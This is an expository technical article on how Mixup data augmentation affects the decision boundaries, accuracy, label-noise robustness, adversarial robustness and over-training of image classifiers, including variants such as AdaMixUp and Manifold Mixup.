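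Two random CIFAR-10 images belong to different classes 90% of the time. A classifier that labels both images correctly and changes its prediction along the segment between them only when necessary would therefore average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 regions per segment. The ResNet-18 networks that Li and colleagues trained averaged 3.26, which is more than one unnecessary region. Before training, the average was 1.13 because an untrained network predicts nearly the same class everywhere, so a low count is a good sign only in a network that has learned to classify.

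Li and colleagues trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. The correlation between the region count and the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test error, was 0.98 within each architecture and 0.93 across all three. In further tests with nine architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.98.

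They then trained a ResNet-18 with Mixup over the same range of settings. Mixup lowered the region count and improved generalisation, and the count remained highly correlated with generalisation. Random crops and mirror images also lowered the count, but they improved accuracy by more than the change in the count would suggest.

Mixup trains on the same segments along which Li and colleagues count, which makes the result less surprising. A network that matched every mixed label would change its prediction once between two classes and never within a class, which gives the minimum average count of 1.9. A lower count on these segments therefore partly confirms that the network learned its training task, as with the earlier test of predictions on blends. Segments between test images, or lines that continue beyond the training images, would be a harder test. Li and colleagues tried both when they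 checked the correlation for standard networks. Extending the lines by three segment lengths at each end raised the average count from 3.56 to 6.39 but lowered the correlation only from 0.98 to 0.93.

A correlation across finished networks also doesn't show that fewer regions cause better generalisation. Most of the overfitting in the ResNet-18 networks took place with hardly any change in fragmentation. Between epochs 40 and 160, their average generalisation gap grew from 7.3 to 31.7 percentage points, while the region count rose only from 3.02 to 3.27. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) likewise reports little change in fragmentation while a ResNet-18 trains on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. In some other settings, fragmentation rose while the network memorised atypical examples.

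In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) plotted the class regions of many networks on planes, each defined by three images. When a network was only just large enough to fit its training set, its class regions were small and fragmented, and they differed from one training run to the next. Much narrower and much wider networks had fewer, more reproducible regions. On five planes through CIFAR-10 training images, the regions of a ResNet-18 looked almost the same with and without Mixup.

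This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but five pictures could easily fail to show a fall of a few tenths in an average. The networks also probably differed in how much Mixup could improve them. A generalisation gap of about 32 points is very large for CIFAR-10, where Zhang and colleagues got a test error of 5.6% with a similar network and ERM. A well-trained network may have far fewer unnecessary regions for Mixup to remove than a badly overfitted one.

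The choice of images matters too. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) uses three images of the same class, so in every extra region on the plane, the classifier assigns a blend of, for example, three frogs to another class. Mixup trains against this kind of error whenever it draws two images of one class. If the images came from different classes, some of the regions would be needed to classify them correctly.

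### Curvature at sampled points

Paiton and colleagues measure curvature in the full input space. For each of 100 test images, they search for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, then for the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on until they have 50 directions. At some of the boundary points they find, they compute the principal curvatures from the first and second derivatives of the difference between two logits. The networks use ELU activations, a smooth alternative to ReLU, because a ReLU network's second derivatives are zero except at its bends.

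Adversarial training flattened the boundary and moved it away from the images. The flattening was stronger near the images than farther away. Paiton and colleagues also found that the training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. Two networks with similar accuracy can therefore have very different boundaries.

Burfitt and colleagues measure the boundary's area rather than its curvature. They sample random points and use an attack to estimate what fraction lie within a small distance ε of the boundary. The region within ε is a thin layer whose volume is roughly 2ε times the boundary's area. When they varied the dropout rate of convolutional networks, the networks with smaller boundaries were more accurate. The pattern was less consistent in fully connected networks.

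Neither study compares Mixup with ERM, and Mixup may not flatten boundaries as adversarial training does. Mixup and adversarial training both seem to increase the distance to the boundary, but Chidambaram and colleagues found that Mixup made the boundary more curved on the separated two-moons data.

### Test accuracy

Accuracy on test images is the simplest measurement of where a boundary lies, since it gives the share of new images on the correct side. The original comparison by Zhang and colleagues, from 2017, used α = 1 and 200 epochs of training. The test errors were:

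| Network | CIFAR-10, ERM | CIFAR-10, Mixup | CIFAR-100, ERM | CIFAR-100, Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 5.6% | 4.2% | 25.6% | 21.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 3.8% | 2.7% | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| DenseNet-BC-190 | 3.7% | 2.7% | 19.0% | 16.8% |

The smallest network classified 140 more of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly when trained with Mixup than with empirical risk minimisation, and 450 more on CIFAR-100. These are net figures, so the number of images that only one of the two trained versions classified correctly may be much larger.

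All of these networks used the weight decay that favoured Mixup. When each method used its better weight decay, the ResNet-18's gain from Mixup on CIFAR-10 was 0.9 points instead of 1.4, so about a third of the original gain came from a poor choice of weight decay for ERM.

Mixup helped most when the network was large or trained for a long time. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs had an error of 23.5% with ERM and 23.3% with Mixup. After 200 epochs, the errors were 23.6% and 22.1%. Zhang and colleagues also classified spoken commands from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. Mixup with α = 0.2 reduced the error of a VGG-11 from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised that of LeNet, a much smaller network, from 10.3% to 11.3%. A small network may be unable to fit the blended examples without losing some accuracy on real ones. With large α on ImageNet, the training error on real images rose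 considerably.

### Mislabelled training images

Zhang and colleagues also replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and left the test labels unchanged. They tried several values of α and reported the best, which was 8 when 20% of the labels were replaced and 32 when 50% or 80% were.

| Labels replaced | Method | Final test error | Training error, true labels | Training error, false labels |
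|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | ERM | 16.6% | 0.05% | 0.28% |
| 20% | Mixup | 6.4% | 2.27% | 86.32% |
| 50% | ERM | 44.6% | 0.26% | 0.64% |
| 50% | Mixup | 12.7% | 5.84% | 85.71% |
| 80% | ERM | 73.9% | 0.62% | 0.83% |
| 80% | Mixup | 30.9% | 18.92% | 85.44% |

A high error on the random labels is good, because it means the network did not learn them. If the random labels were drawn from all ten classes, a tenth of them would be right by chance, so a network that always predicted the true class would have an error of 90%. The network trained with mixup had an error close to 90%.

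These figures are direct evidence about the boundary, since they depend only on which side of it each image is on. With 20% of the labels replaced, 10,000 images have random labels, and the ERM network reproduces all but about 28 of those labels. For example, it assigns a cat photograph labelled "truck" to the truck class, yet it still classifies most new cats correctly, since its test error is only 16.6%. The boundary must therefore separate the mislabelled photograph from most other cats, and the truck region around it must be small or narrow enough that few new photographs fall inside.

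In 3,072 dimensions, a thin corridor could connect such a region to the main truck region without appearing on any of the lines or planes that people plot. False regions can also be large. With 80% of the labels replaced, ERM misclassifies 73.9% of the test images, so the false regions cover most of the space where new images fall.

A network trained with Mixup usually classifies a cat mislabelled "truck" as a cat, without forming a separate truck region around it. With α = 8, only about one blend in 15,000 is more than 90% a single image, excluding blends of an image with itself, so training provides very few targets close to the mislabelled cat. In the cat's other blends, the label "truck" conflicts with what the network has learned from thousands of correctly labelled cats.

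Mixup's protection against false labels is incomplete. At 80% corruption, the Mixup network's test error rose from a best of 25.3% to 30.9% by the end of training. ERM with dropout can also prevent memorisation. With 20% of the labels replaced, it had an error of 83.55% on the false labels, but its final test error was 10.4%, compared with 6.4% for Mixup. Avoiding memorisation of the false labels is evidently not enough to place the boundary well for new images.

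The 86% figure comes from strong mixing, so it does not measure Mixup's effect at its usual setting. The original experiments on clean CIFAR-10 used α = 1.

### Weak and strong adversarial attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an attack with a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss at the image and changes every pixel value by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

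x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ)

An iterative version takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Zhang and colleagues applied both to ResNet-101 networks trained on ImageNet, with changes of at most 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 and ten steps for the iterative attack. They computed the gradients either from the network under attack or from a separate network trained with ERM. The resulting error rates were:

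| Attack | Source of the gradients | ERM | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Network under attack | 90.7% | 75.2% |
| Ten steps | Network under attack | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| One step | Separate ERM network | 57.0% | 46.0% |
| Ten steps | Separate ERM network | 57.3% | 40.9% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the Mixup network as 2.7 times more robust to the one-step attack, the ratio of its 24.8% accuracy to ERM's 9.3%. The advantage disappears against the ten-step attack. If a prediction counts as correct when the true class is among the top five, Mixup did slightly worse than ERM against ten steps, with an error of 95.8% compared with 93.4%.

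The ten-step result shows that the Mixup network's boundary also lies within the allowed range of almost every image. The one-step attack misses it more often because it moves in a straight line chosen at the start. If the loss surface bends, that line may not cross the boundary, whereas an attack that recomputes the gradient can change direction.

The rows with a separate ERM network have another explanation. An image altered to cross one ERM network's boundary often crosses another ERM network's boundary too, but it crosses a Mixup network's boundary less often. This suggests the Mixup boundary lies in a different place. This difference offers little protection against an attacker who can compute gradients from the Mixup network itself.

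Zhang, Deng and colleagues theoretically relate the Mixup loss to the loss under small perturbations. They also find that Mixup improves accuracy under FGSM attacks on SVHN. They expect the benefit to apply mainly to small, single-step attacks and leave it to future work whether Mixup combined with adversarial training would resist stronger attacks.

These results are compatible with the larger distances that Oh and Yun measured. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and changing each of them by 4 out of 255 gives a total change of length 6.1. If Mixup doubled the margin from 0.5 to 1, the boundary would still be much closer than 6.1.

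In standard networks, images lie very close to the decision boundary. Paiton and colleagues estimate that changes of length 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1, reduce a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95% to 2%. Spread evenly over a whole image, such a change alters each value by about one level out of 255. An adversarially trained network was still 80% accurate under changes of the same length.

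An average distance can also hide the images that are easiest to attack. Suppose one network has a margin of 1 for every image, and another has a margin of 2 for 90% of images and 0.1 for the rest. The second network has the larger average margin, 1.81, but an attack of length 0.5 succeeds on 10% of its images and on none of the first network's.

Averaging over directions is even more misleading. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance m from an image in d dimensions, a step in a random direction typically has to be about √d times m long to reach it. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so a network can withstand a lot of random noise and still fail under a tiny change in certain directions. There are many such directions. Paiton and colleagues found that, in the standard network, even the tenth perpendicular direction crossed the boundary within a distance of 0.25 for about nine images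 in ten. Guaranteeing robustness would require a lower bound on each image's distance to the boundary, but an attack can provide only an upper bound.

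## When mixed labels contradict real data

Mixup blends two inputs and assumes that the same blend of their labels is a reasonable target. If the blended input lies on or near a real example of another class, its mixed label conflicts with the real label. This conflict can shift the decision boundary and, in the worst case, leave a real example on the wrong side.

### Three points on a line

In the smallest example, from Chidambaram and colleagues, class A has points at 0 and 2, and class B has a point at 1. Mixup labels every blend of the two A points as A, including the equal blend, which lands on the B point.

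With α = 1, two segments cover the interval from 0 to 1. The segment from 0 to 1 has a share 1 − x of A. The segment from 0 to 2 is entirely A, but it is twice as long, so it counts half as much. The Mixup-optimal probability of A is their weighted average:

P(A) = ⅔(1 − x) + ⅓ = 1 − 2x/3

This equals one half at x = 0.75, and by symmetry the other boundary is at 1.25. Class B keeps an interval of length 0.5, half the length it would have with boundaries at the midpoints, 0.5 and 1.5.

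With α = 2, fewer blends fall near the ends of a segment and more fall near its middle. The B example is at the end of both short segments but in the middle of the long one. Between 0 and 1, the probability of B becomes

P(B) = 8x(1 − x) / (10 − 9x)

The predicted probability of class B peaks at 0.46 near x = 0.76 and falls back to 0 as x approaches 1. The exact minimiser of the Mixup loss therefore predicts class A everywhere except at x = 1, where blends of the B example with itself determine the prediction.

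A continuous network cannot give a single point a different class from all the points around it. Chidambaram and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden units on the three examples and recorded the probability it gave class A at the B example. The last column of the table gives the average label of all blends within 0.12 of that example.

| α | Trained network | Average label within 0.12 |
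|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| 32 | 0.603 | 0.57 |
| 128 | 0.650 | 0.65 |

A radius of 0.12 matches the first value exactly and comes close to the other two, so the network behaves roughly as if it averaged labels over a small neighbourhood. Of the nine ordered pairs of examples, two combine the A examples with each other and one combines the B example with itself. For very large α, the blends from all three pairs fall at 1, so the probability of A there approaches 2/3.

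Even at α = 32, averaging over a smaller radius, such as 0.06, would classify the B example correctly by lowering the probability of A to 0.43, but the B region would extend only 0.06 to either side. A network can therefore classify all its training examples correctly and still have a badly placed boundary.

More points make the problem worse. On a line of ten points with alternating labels, the network trained with Mixup did not fit all the examples even at α = 1. With ten points, each example's pair with itself is one of 100 pairs, compared with one of nine for three points, and more segments pass over each point. ERM did not fit this dataset perfectly either, so some of the difficulty comes from the network itself.

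Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that this failure cannot occur if no training example lies on a line segment between an example of another class and any other example. The Mixup-optimal classifier is then continuous at every training example, so it assigns blends near an example to that example's class.

### Collisions between images

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, use the term "manifold intrusion" for conflicts between mixed labels and the correct labels of valid inputs. The manifold is the set of valid inputs, such as all images of handwritten digits, and they assume that each has exactly one correct label. If the blends of two digits are themselves valid digits over a range of mixing weights, no classifier can match both the correct labels and the mixed ones. They show blends of a 1 and a 5 from the MNIST digit dataset that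 look like an 8 but are labelled half 1 and half 5. They argue that such contradictions cause underfitting.

In one set of experiments, Mixup with its default α raised the test error on four of eight datasets. The error rose from 0.52% to 0.57% on MNIST, from 7.7% to 7.9% on a fifth of CIFAR-10, from 28.5% to 29.4% on a fifth of CIFAR-100, and from 53.0% to 54.9% on small crops of ImageNet photographs. The MNIST difference is only five of 10,000 images. Label conflict also does not explain why Mixup helped on the full CIFAR datasets but not on a fifth of their data, because the share of blends that resemble a third class should be about the same in both cases.

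Chidambaram and colleagues dispute that such conflicts degrade performance on standard image datasets. They trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 50 epochs. Even with Mixup at α = 1024, its accuracy on the unmixed training images was within 1% of ERM's. They also blended images from a fifth of each dataset and measured how close the blends came to training images of classes not in the blend. The smallest distance was 11.4 for MNIST, 17.7 for CIFAR-10 and 12.9 for CIFAR-100. The distances to test images were slightly larger.

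The argument uses the Lipschitz constant L, which limits the change in a network's output over a distance d to Ld. Changing a probability from 0 to 1 over a distance of 11.4 requires an L of only about 0.09, and estimates for deep networks are much larger. A network can therefore fit both the blend and the nearest real image.

This shows that the two targets are compatible, but not that the boundary between them is well placed. Euclidean distance is a poor guide to whether two images show the same thing. Moving a digit sideways by two pixels changes many pixel values but leaves it the same digit, so a blend can look like an 8 and still be far from every 8 in the training set. To recognise new 8s, a network has to give similar outputs to images that are far apart, and a mixed label on a blend that looks like an 8 makes that harder. The search also covered few blends. For CIFAR-10, one epoch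 on a fifth of the data gives 10,000 blends out of about 50 million possible pairs, so the closest possible blend is probably nearer than the closest one found.

In *inversedMixup*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mixed the numerical representations of two sentences and used a large language model to turn the result back into a sentence they could inspect. An even blend of a question asking for a description of the Milky Way and one asking what year Mercury was discovered became a question asking for a planet's name, which belongs to a third class. In 100 such sentences judged by GPT-4o, conflicts between the sentence and its mixed label were less common when one of the originals dominated the blend.

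This method probably overstates the problem. The language model always writes a fluent sentence, and a fluent question usually belongs clearly to one class, so it will rarely match a label split evenly between two. Still, blends that belong to a third class are harder to explain by decoding alone.

*Intra-Cluster Mixup* (2025) links conflict to accuracy more directly, but only for complementary-label learning, where each label names a class the example does not belong to. A blend can therefore receive a label that rules out its true class. On CIFAR-10, a higher share of such errors lowered a ResNet-18's performance. The paper recommends mixing only images from the same cluster, with clusters based on features from a pretrained network.

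### Over-training

Label conflict may also explain why Mixup can fail when training lasts too long. In long CIFAR-10 runs by Liu and colleagues, Mixup's test error fell and then rose, although Mixup outperformed ERM for the first 400 epochs. The same rise occurred with a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, and it came sooner with fewer training images. Random crops and mirror images delayed the rise considerably, but it still appeared in runs of up to 7,000 epochs on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images. On the full SVHN dataset, long training also reduced ERM's accuracy, so over-training is not always specific to Mixup.

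Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to label noise, meaning the difference between a blend's mixed label and its true one. If a blend labelled 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog certainly shows a cat, a class drawn with those probabilities is wrong 40% of the time. In general, the probability of a wrong draw is at least the total variation distance between the mixed label and the true class probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. This distance is zero for every blend only if the true probabilities change linearly along every segment between two training examples.

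This notion of noise is broader than label conflict, because a blend can have a noisy label without being near any real example. So the large distances that Chidambaram and colleagues measured do not rule out the explanation.

Training on more blends does not average this noise away. If the true function is x², the mixed label of two points x and x′ is too high by exactly

λ(1 − λ)(x − x′)²

This error is never negative, so the errors of different blends cannot cancel.

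To explain the U-shape, Liu and colleagues analyse a regression model with fixed random features and squared loss, in which gradient descent changes only the final weights. Each direction in the space of weights can be treated separately. After training for a time t with learning rate η, the error in a direction is

e^(−ημt) × initial error + (1 − e^(−ημt)) × error from label noise

Here μ measures how strongly the features vary in that direction. The initial error shrinks while the error from label noise grows. If the initial error starts at 1, the noise error grows to 0.5, and their signs are unrelated, the average squared error falls from 1 to 0.20 before rising to 0.25.

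An upper bound derived for the test error under Mixup is U-shaped. This does not prove that the error itself is U-shaped, but it was in a small experiment with 20 training examples of ten features each, labelled by a second, randomly initialised network. The test loss under Mixup fell and then rose during training, while under ERM it levelled off, though Mixup still did better than ERM.

The theory makes the explanation plausible for image classifiers but doesn't establish it, because these classifiers learn their own features and use cross-entropy. The gradient norm on CIFAR-10 also supports the explanation. It fell to zero by the end of training under ERM but grew under Mixup, as it does temporarily when ERM fits random labels.

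### How α and training length interact

A larger α produces more even blends, which raises the average of the factor λ(1 − λ). The average is 0.07 for α = 0.2 and 0.17 for α = 1, and it approaches 0.25 as the blends become even. For the function x², raising α from 0.2 to 1 therefore more than doubles the average label error. In the small regression experiment, the test loss began to rise earlier when the fixed mixing weight was closer to one half. Strong mixing should thus need a shorter training run, at least when the original labels are clean.

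Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018) show in *Manifold Mixup* how much the effect of α depends on the data. They trained a ResNet-18 for 2,000 epochs on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 55.5% without Mixup to 56.5% with α = 0.2, but fell to 52.7% with α = 1 and 44.2% with α = 2. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed between 96.7% and 96.8% for every α from 0.5 to 2. The results do not show whether a shorter run would have prevented the drop in accuracy on TinyImageNet.

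A comparison between two studies also suggests over-training with Mixup. Verma and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 1,200 epochs, six times as long as Zhang and colleagues. Their ERM error was 24.0%, 1.6 points lower than in the earlier study, but their Mixup error was 22.1%, 1.0 point higher. On CIFAR-10, however, both methods improved with longer training.

False labels in the original data can reverse the pattern. Hanselle and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 25% label noise and found that Mixup's advantage over ERM grew from 1.8 percentage points after 60 epochs to 7.2 after 180. When they used validation data to choose the length of each run, the advantage was only 1.9 points. Most of the growth came from training ERM past its best point, where it fits the false labels. In this setting, large values of α can help more than the extra label noise hurts, as in the earlier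 experiments with corrupted labels. A comparison at one fixed training length can favour either method.

### Choosing or relabelling the blends

Guo and colleagues' remedy, AdaMixUp, learns which mixing weights to use. One network takes a pair of examples and outputs an interval from which to sample their mixing weight. A second network, the intrusion discriminator, learns to tell blends from real inputs, and its loss also trains the first network to avoid weights that produce blends that look real. The classifier trains on the blends and the unmixed examples.

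The learned intervals are narrow, running on average from 0.484 to 0.513 on CIFAR-10, so nearly all blends are close to even. These blends have the largest label errors in the analysis by Liu and colleagues. The discriminator probably favours them because an even mix of two photographs is easy to recognise as a blend. A blend that is 95% one photograph looks real, but its label is also nearly correct, so a realistic blend does not necessarily have a wrong label. The even blends set targets near the midpoints between classes, and the unmixed examples determine which class lies on each side.

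| Method | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 5.53% | 25.60% |
| Mixup | 4.24% | 21.14% |
| AdaMixUp without the discriminator | 3.83% | 24.75% |
| AdaMixUp | 3.52% | 20.97% |

On CIFAR-10, more than half of AdaMixUp's gain over Mixup remains without the discriminator, so that part cannot come from avoiding conflicts between mixed labels and real data. Some of it may come from also training on unmixed examples. On CIFAR-100, the discriminator matters much more, but the full AdaMixUp method is only slightly better than ordinary Mixup.

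Local Mixup, by Baena and colleagues, limits mixing between distant examples. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* describes it as weighting each blend's loss by the distance between the original examples. In the example of three points on a line, removing the blends of the points at 0 and 2 removes the conflict, and the boundaries return to 0.5 and 1.5. The method relies on distance to identify which pairs conflict, but distance is often a poor guide for images.

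Kong and colleagues instead keep the blended sentences and use a language model to assign each one a single class. This removes the gradual change of label and puts the boundary wherever the assigned class changes. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, accuracy was 96.0% without augmentation, 95.7% with ordinary Mixup and 96.5% with their method. They report that the new labels worked better than the mixed ones, but much of the gain over Mixup may come from training on readable sentences.

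### Returning to unmixed data

A simpler remedy for over-training is to stop training early or finish with ERM. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Liu and colleagues avoided the late rise in test error by switching to ERM at a suitable epoch. Switching too early brought little benefit, and switching too late did not remove the noise the network had already fitted. After the switch, the gradient norm dropped to zero almost at once because the network already classified the real examples confidently. The switch therefore probably moves the boundary very little.

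Adding the loss on unmixed examples throughout training is less effective. When the Mixup term had a weight of 0.1, test error still rose, but later. With a weight of 2, the result was almost the same as with ordinary Mixup.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance*, tested the opposite schedule, leaving Mixup off at the start of training. They argue that mixed examples are too difficult for a network that has barely started to learn. On CIFAR-100, leaving Mixup out for the first 15 of 500 epochs raised a ResNet-34's accuracy slightly, from 79.9% to 80.2%, averaged over 11 runs. Waiting 25 epochs lowered it to 76.9%, although sudden jumps in the gradients may be partly responsible. Pausing Mixup for 20 epochs from epoch 50, 250 or 400 made no difference, but these pauses do not test a final switch to ERM because Mixup resumed after each one.

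### Mixing hidden representations

Manifold Mixup can blend examples at a hidden layer instead of at the input. At each training step, the program picks a layer at random, which may be the input itself, and runs two batches through the network up to that layer. It then mixes their representations and labels and runs the rest of the network on the result. The gradient update changes the layers before the mixing as well as those after it.

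Mixing images in the right representation can be far more useful than mixing their pixels. Verma and colleagues generated images from known factors, such as the angle of rotation. They trained a network to tell strong rotation in one direction from strong rotation in the other, then tested it on smaller rotations. Accuracy was 1.6% without mixing and 0% with pixel mixing, but 94.8% when they mixed the true angles and drew the corresponding images. This is an idealised case, since a network has to learn its own representation.

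Ordinary Mixup blends fixed inputs, so segments with conflicting labels stay in place. Manifold Mixup blends hidden representations, which the earlier layers can move until the conflict disappears. On the three-point line, those layers could map both A examples to the hidden value 0 and the B example to 1. All blends of the two A examples then lie at 0, and a final layer with P(A) = 1 − h, where h is the hidden value, matches every mixed label.

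Verma and colleagues prove that such an arrangement exists for any finite dataset if the layers before and after the mixing can represent any function and the hidden layer has at least K − 1 dimensions, where K is the number of classes. In a hidden layer with D dimensions, an optimal arrangement lets each class vary in at most D − K + 1 dimensions, so each class collapses to a point when D = K − 1. They call this loss of variation "flattening". The theorem constrains wide layers only slightly, since with ten classes in a layer of 512 units, each class could still vary in 503 dimensions.

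"Manifold Mixup: Better Representations by Interpolating Hidden States" reports more flattening than its theorem requires. The singular values of each class's hidden representations measure their spread in each direction. In networks trained on MNIST, the sum of all but the largest singular value was 78.7 for the baseline, 66.9 with ordinary Mixup and 41.0 with Manifold Mixup.

The Manifold Mixup paper compares the methods on two-dimensional spirals, using a network that has a hidden layer of two units. With ERM, the boundary was irregular and the network was confident almost everywhere. Manifold Mixup produced a smoother boundary, flattened the hidden representations of each class and left wide regions of low confidence between them. Ordinary Mixup also produced regions of low confidence but did not flatten the representations. As with the other toy plots, the smoothness is judged by eye.

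Removing the conflict in a hidden layer does not settle where the boundary lies among the inputs. On the three-point line, the hidden value could jump from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 or at x = 0.9, and the loss on hidden blends would be the same. As under ERM, there would be no targets between the examples in input space. Mixing at the input in some of the steps supplies these targets, though it also brings back some of the conflict. Test accuracy for different choices of layers is consistent with this:

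| Where mixing takes place | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (ERM) | 95.27% | 76.40% |
| Input only | 96.73% | 78.15% |
| After the first and second blocks | 96.35% | 78.69% |
| After the second block only | 95.19% | 76.50% |
| Input and after both blocks | 97.23% | 79.60% |

Another test supports the idea that the earlier layers must adapt. When Verma and colleagues blocked the gradient from reaching the layers before the mixing, a ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.95% with the full method to 4.33%. The error was 3.82% with ordinary Mixup and 4.83% with ERM.

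Mixing in hidden layers does not always remove label conflict. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) points out that the learned representation may not have a suitable shape, and suggests restricting hidden mixing to nearby examples too. When Guo and colleagues applied AdaMixUp just before the final layer, its error on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.52% to 4.94%, and the discriminator could no longer reliably tell blends from real examples. Manifold Mixup is also sensitive to α. On TinyImageNet, its accuracy fell from 58.7% at α = 0.2 to 48.1% at α = 2, below ERM's 55.5%.
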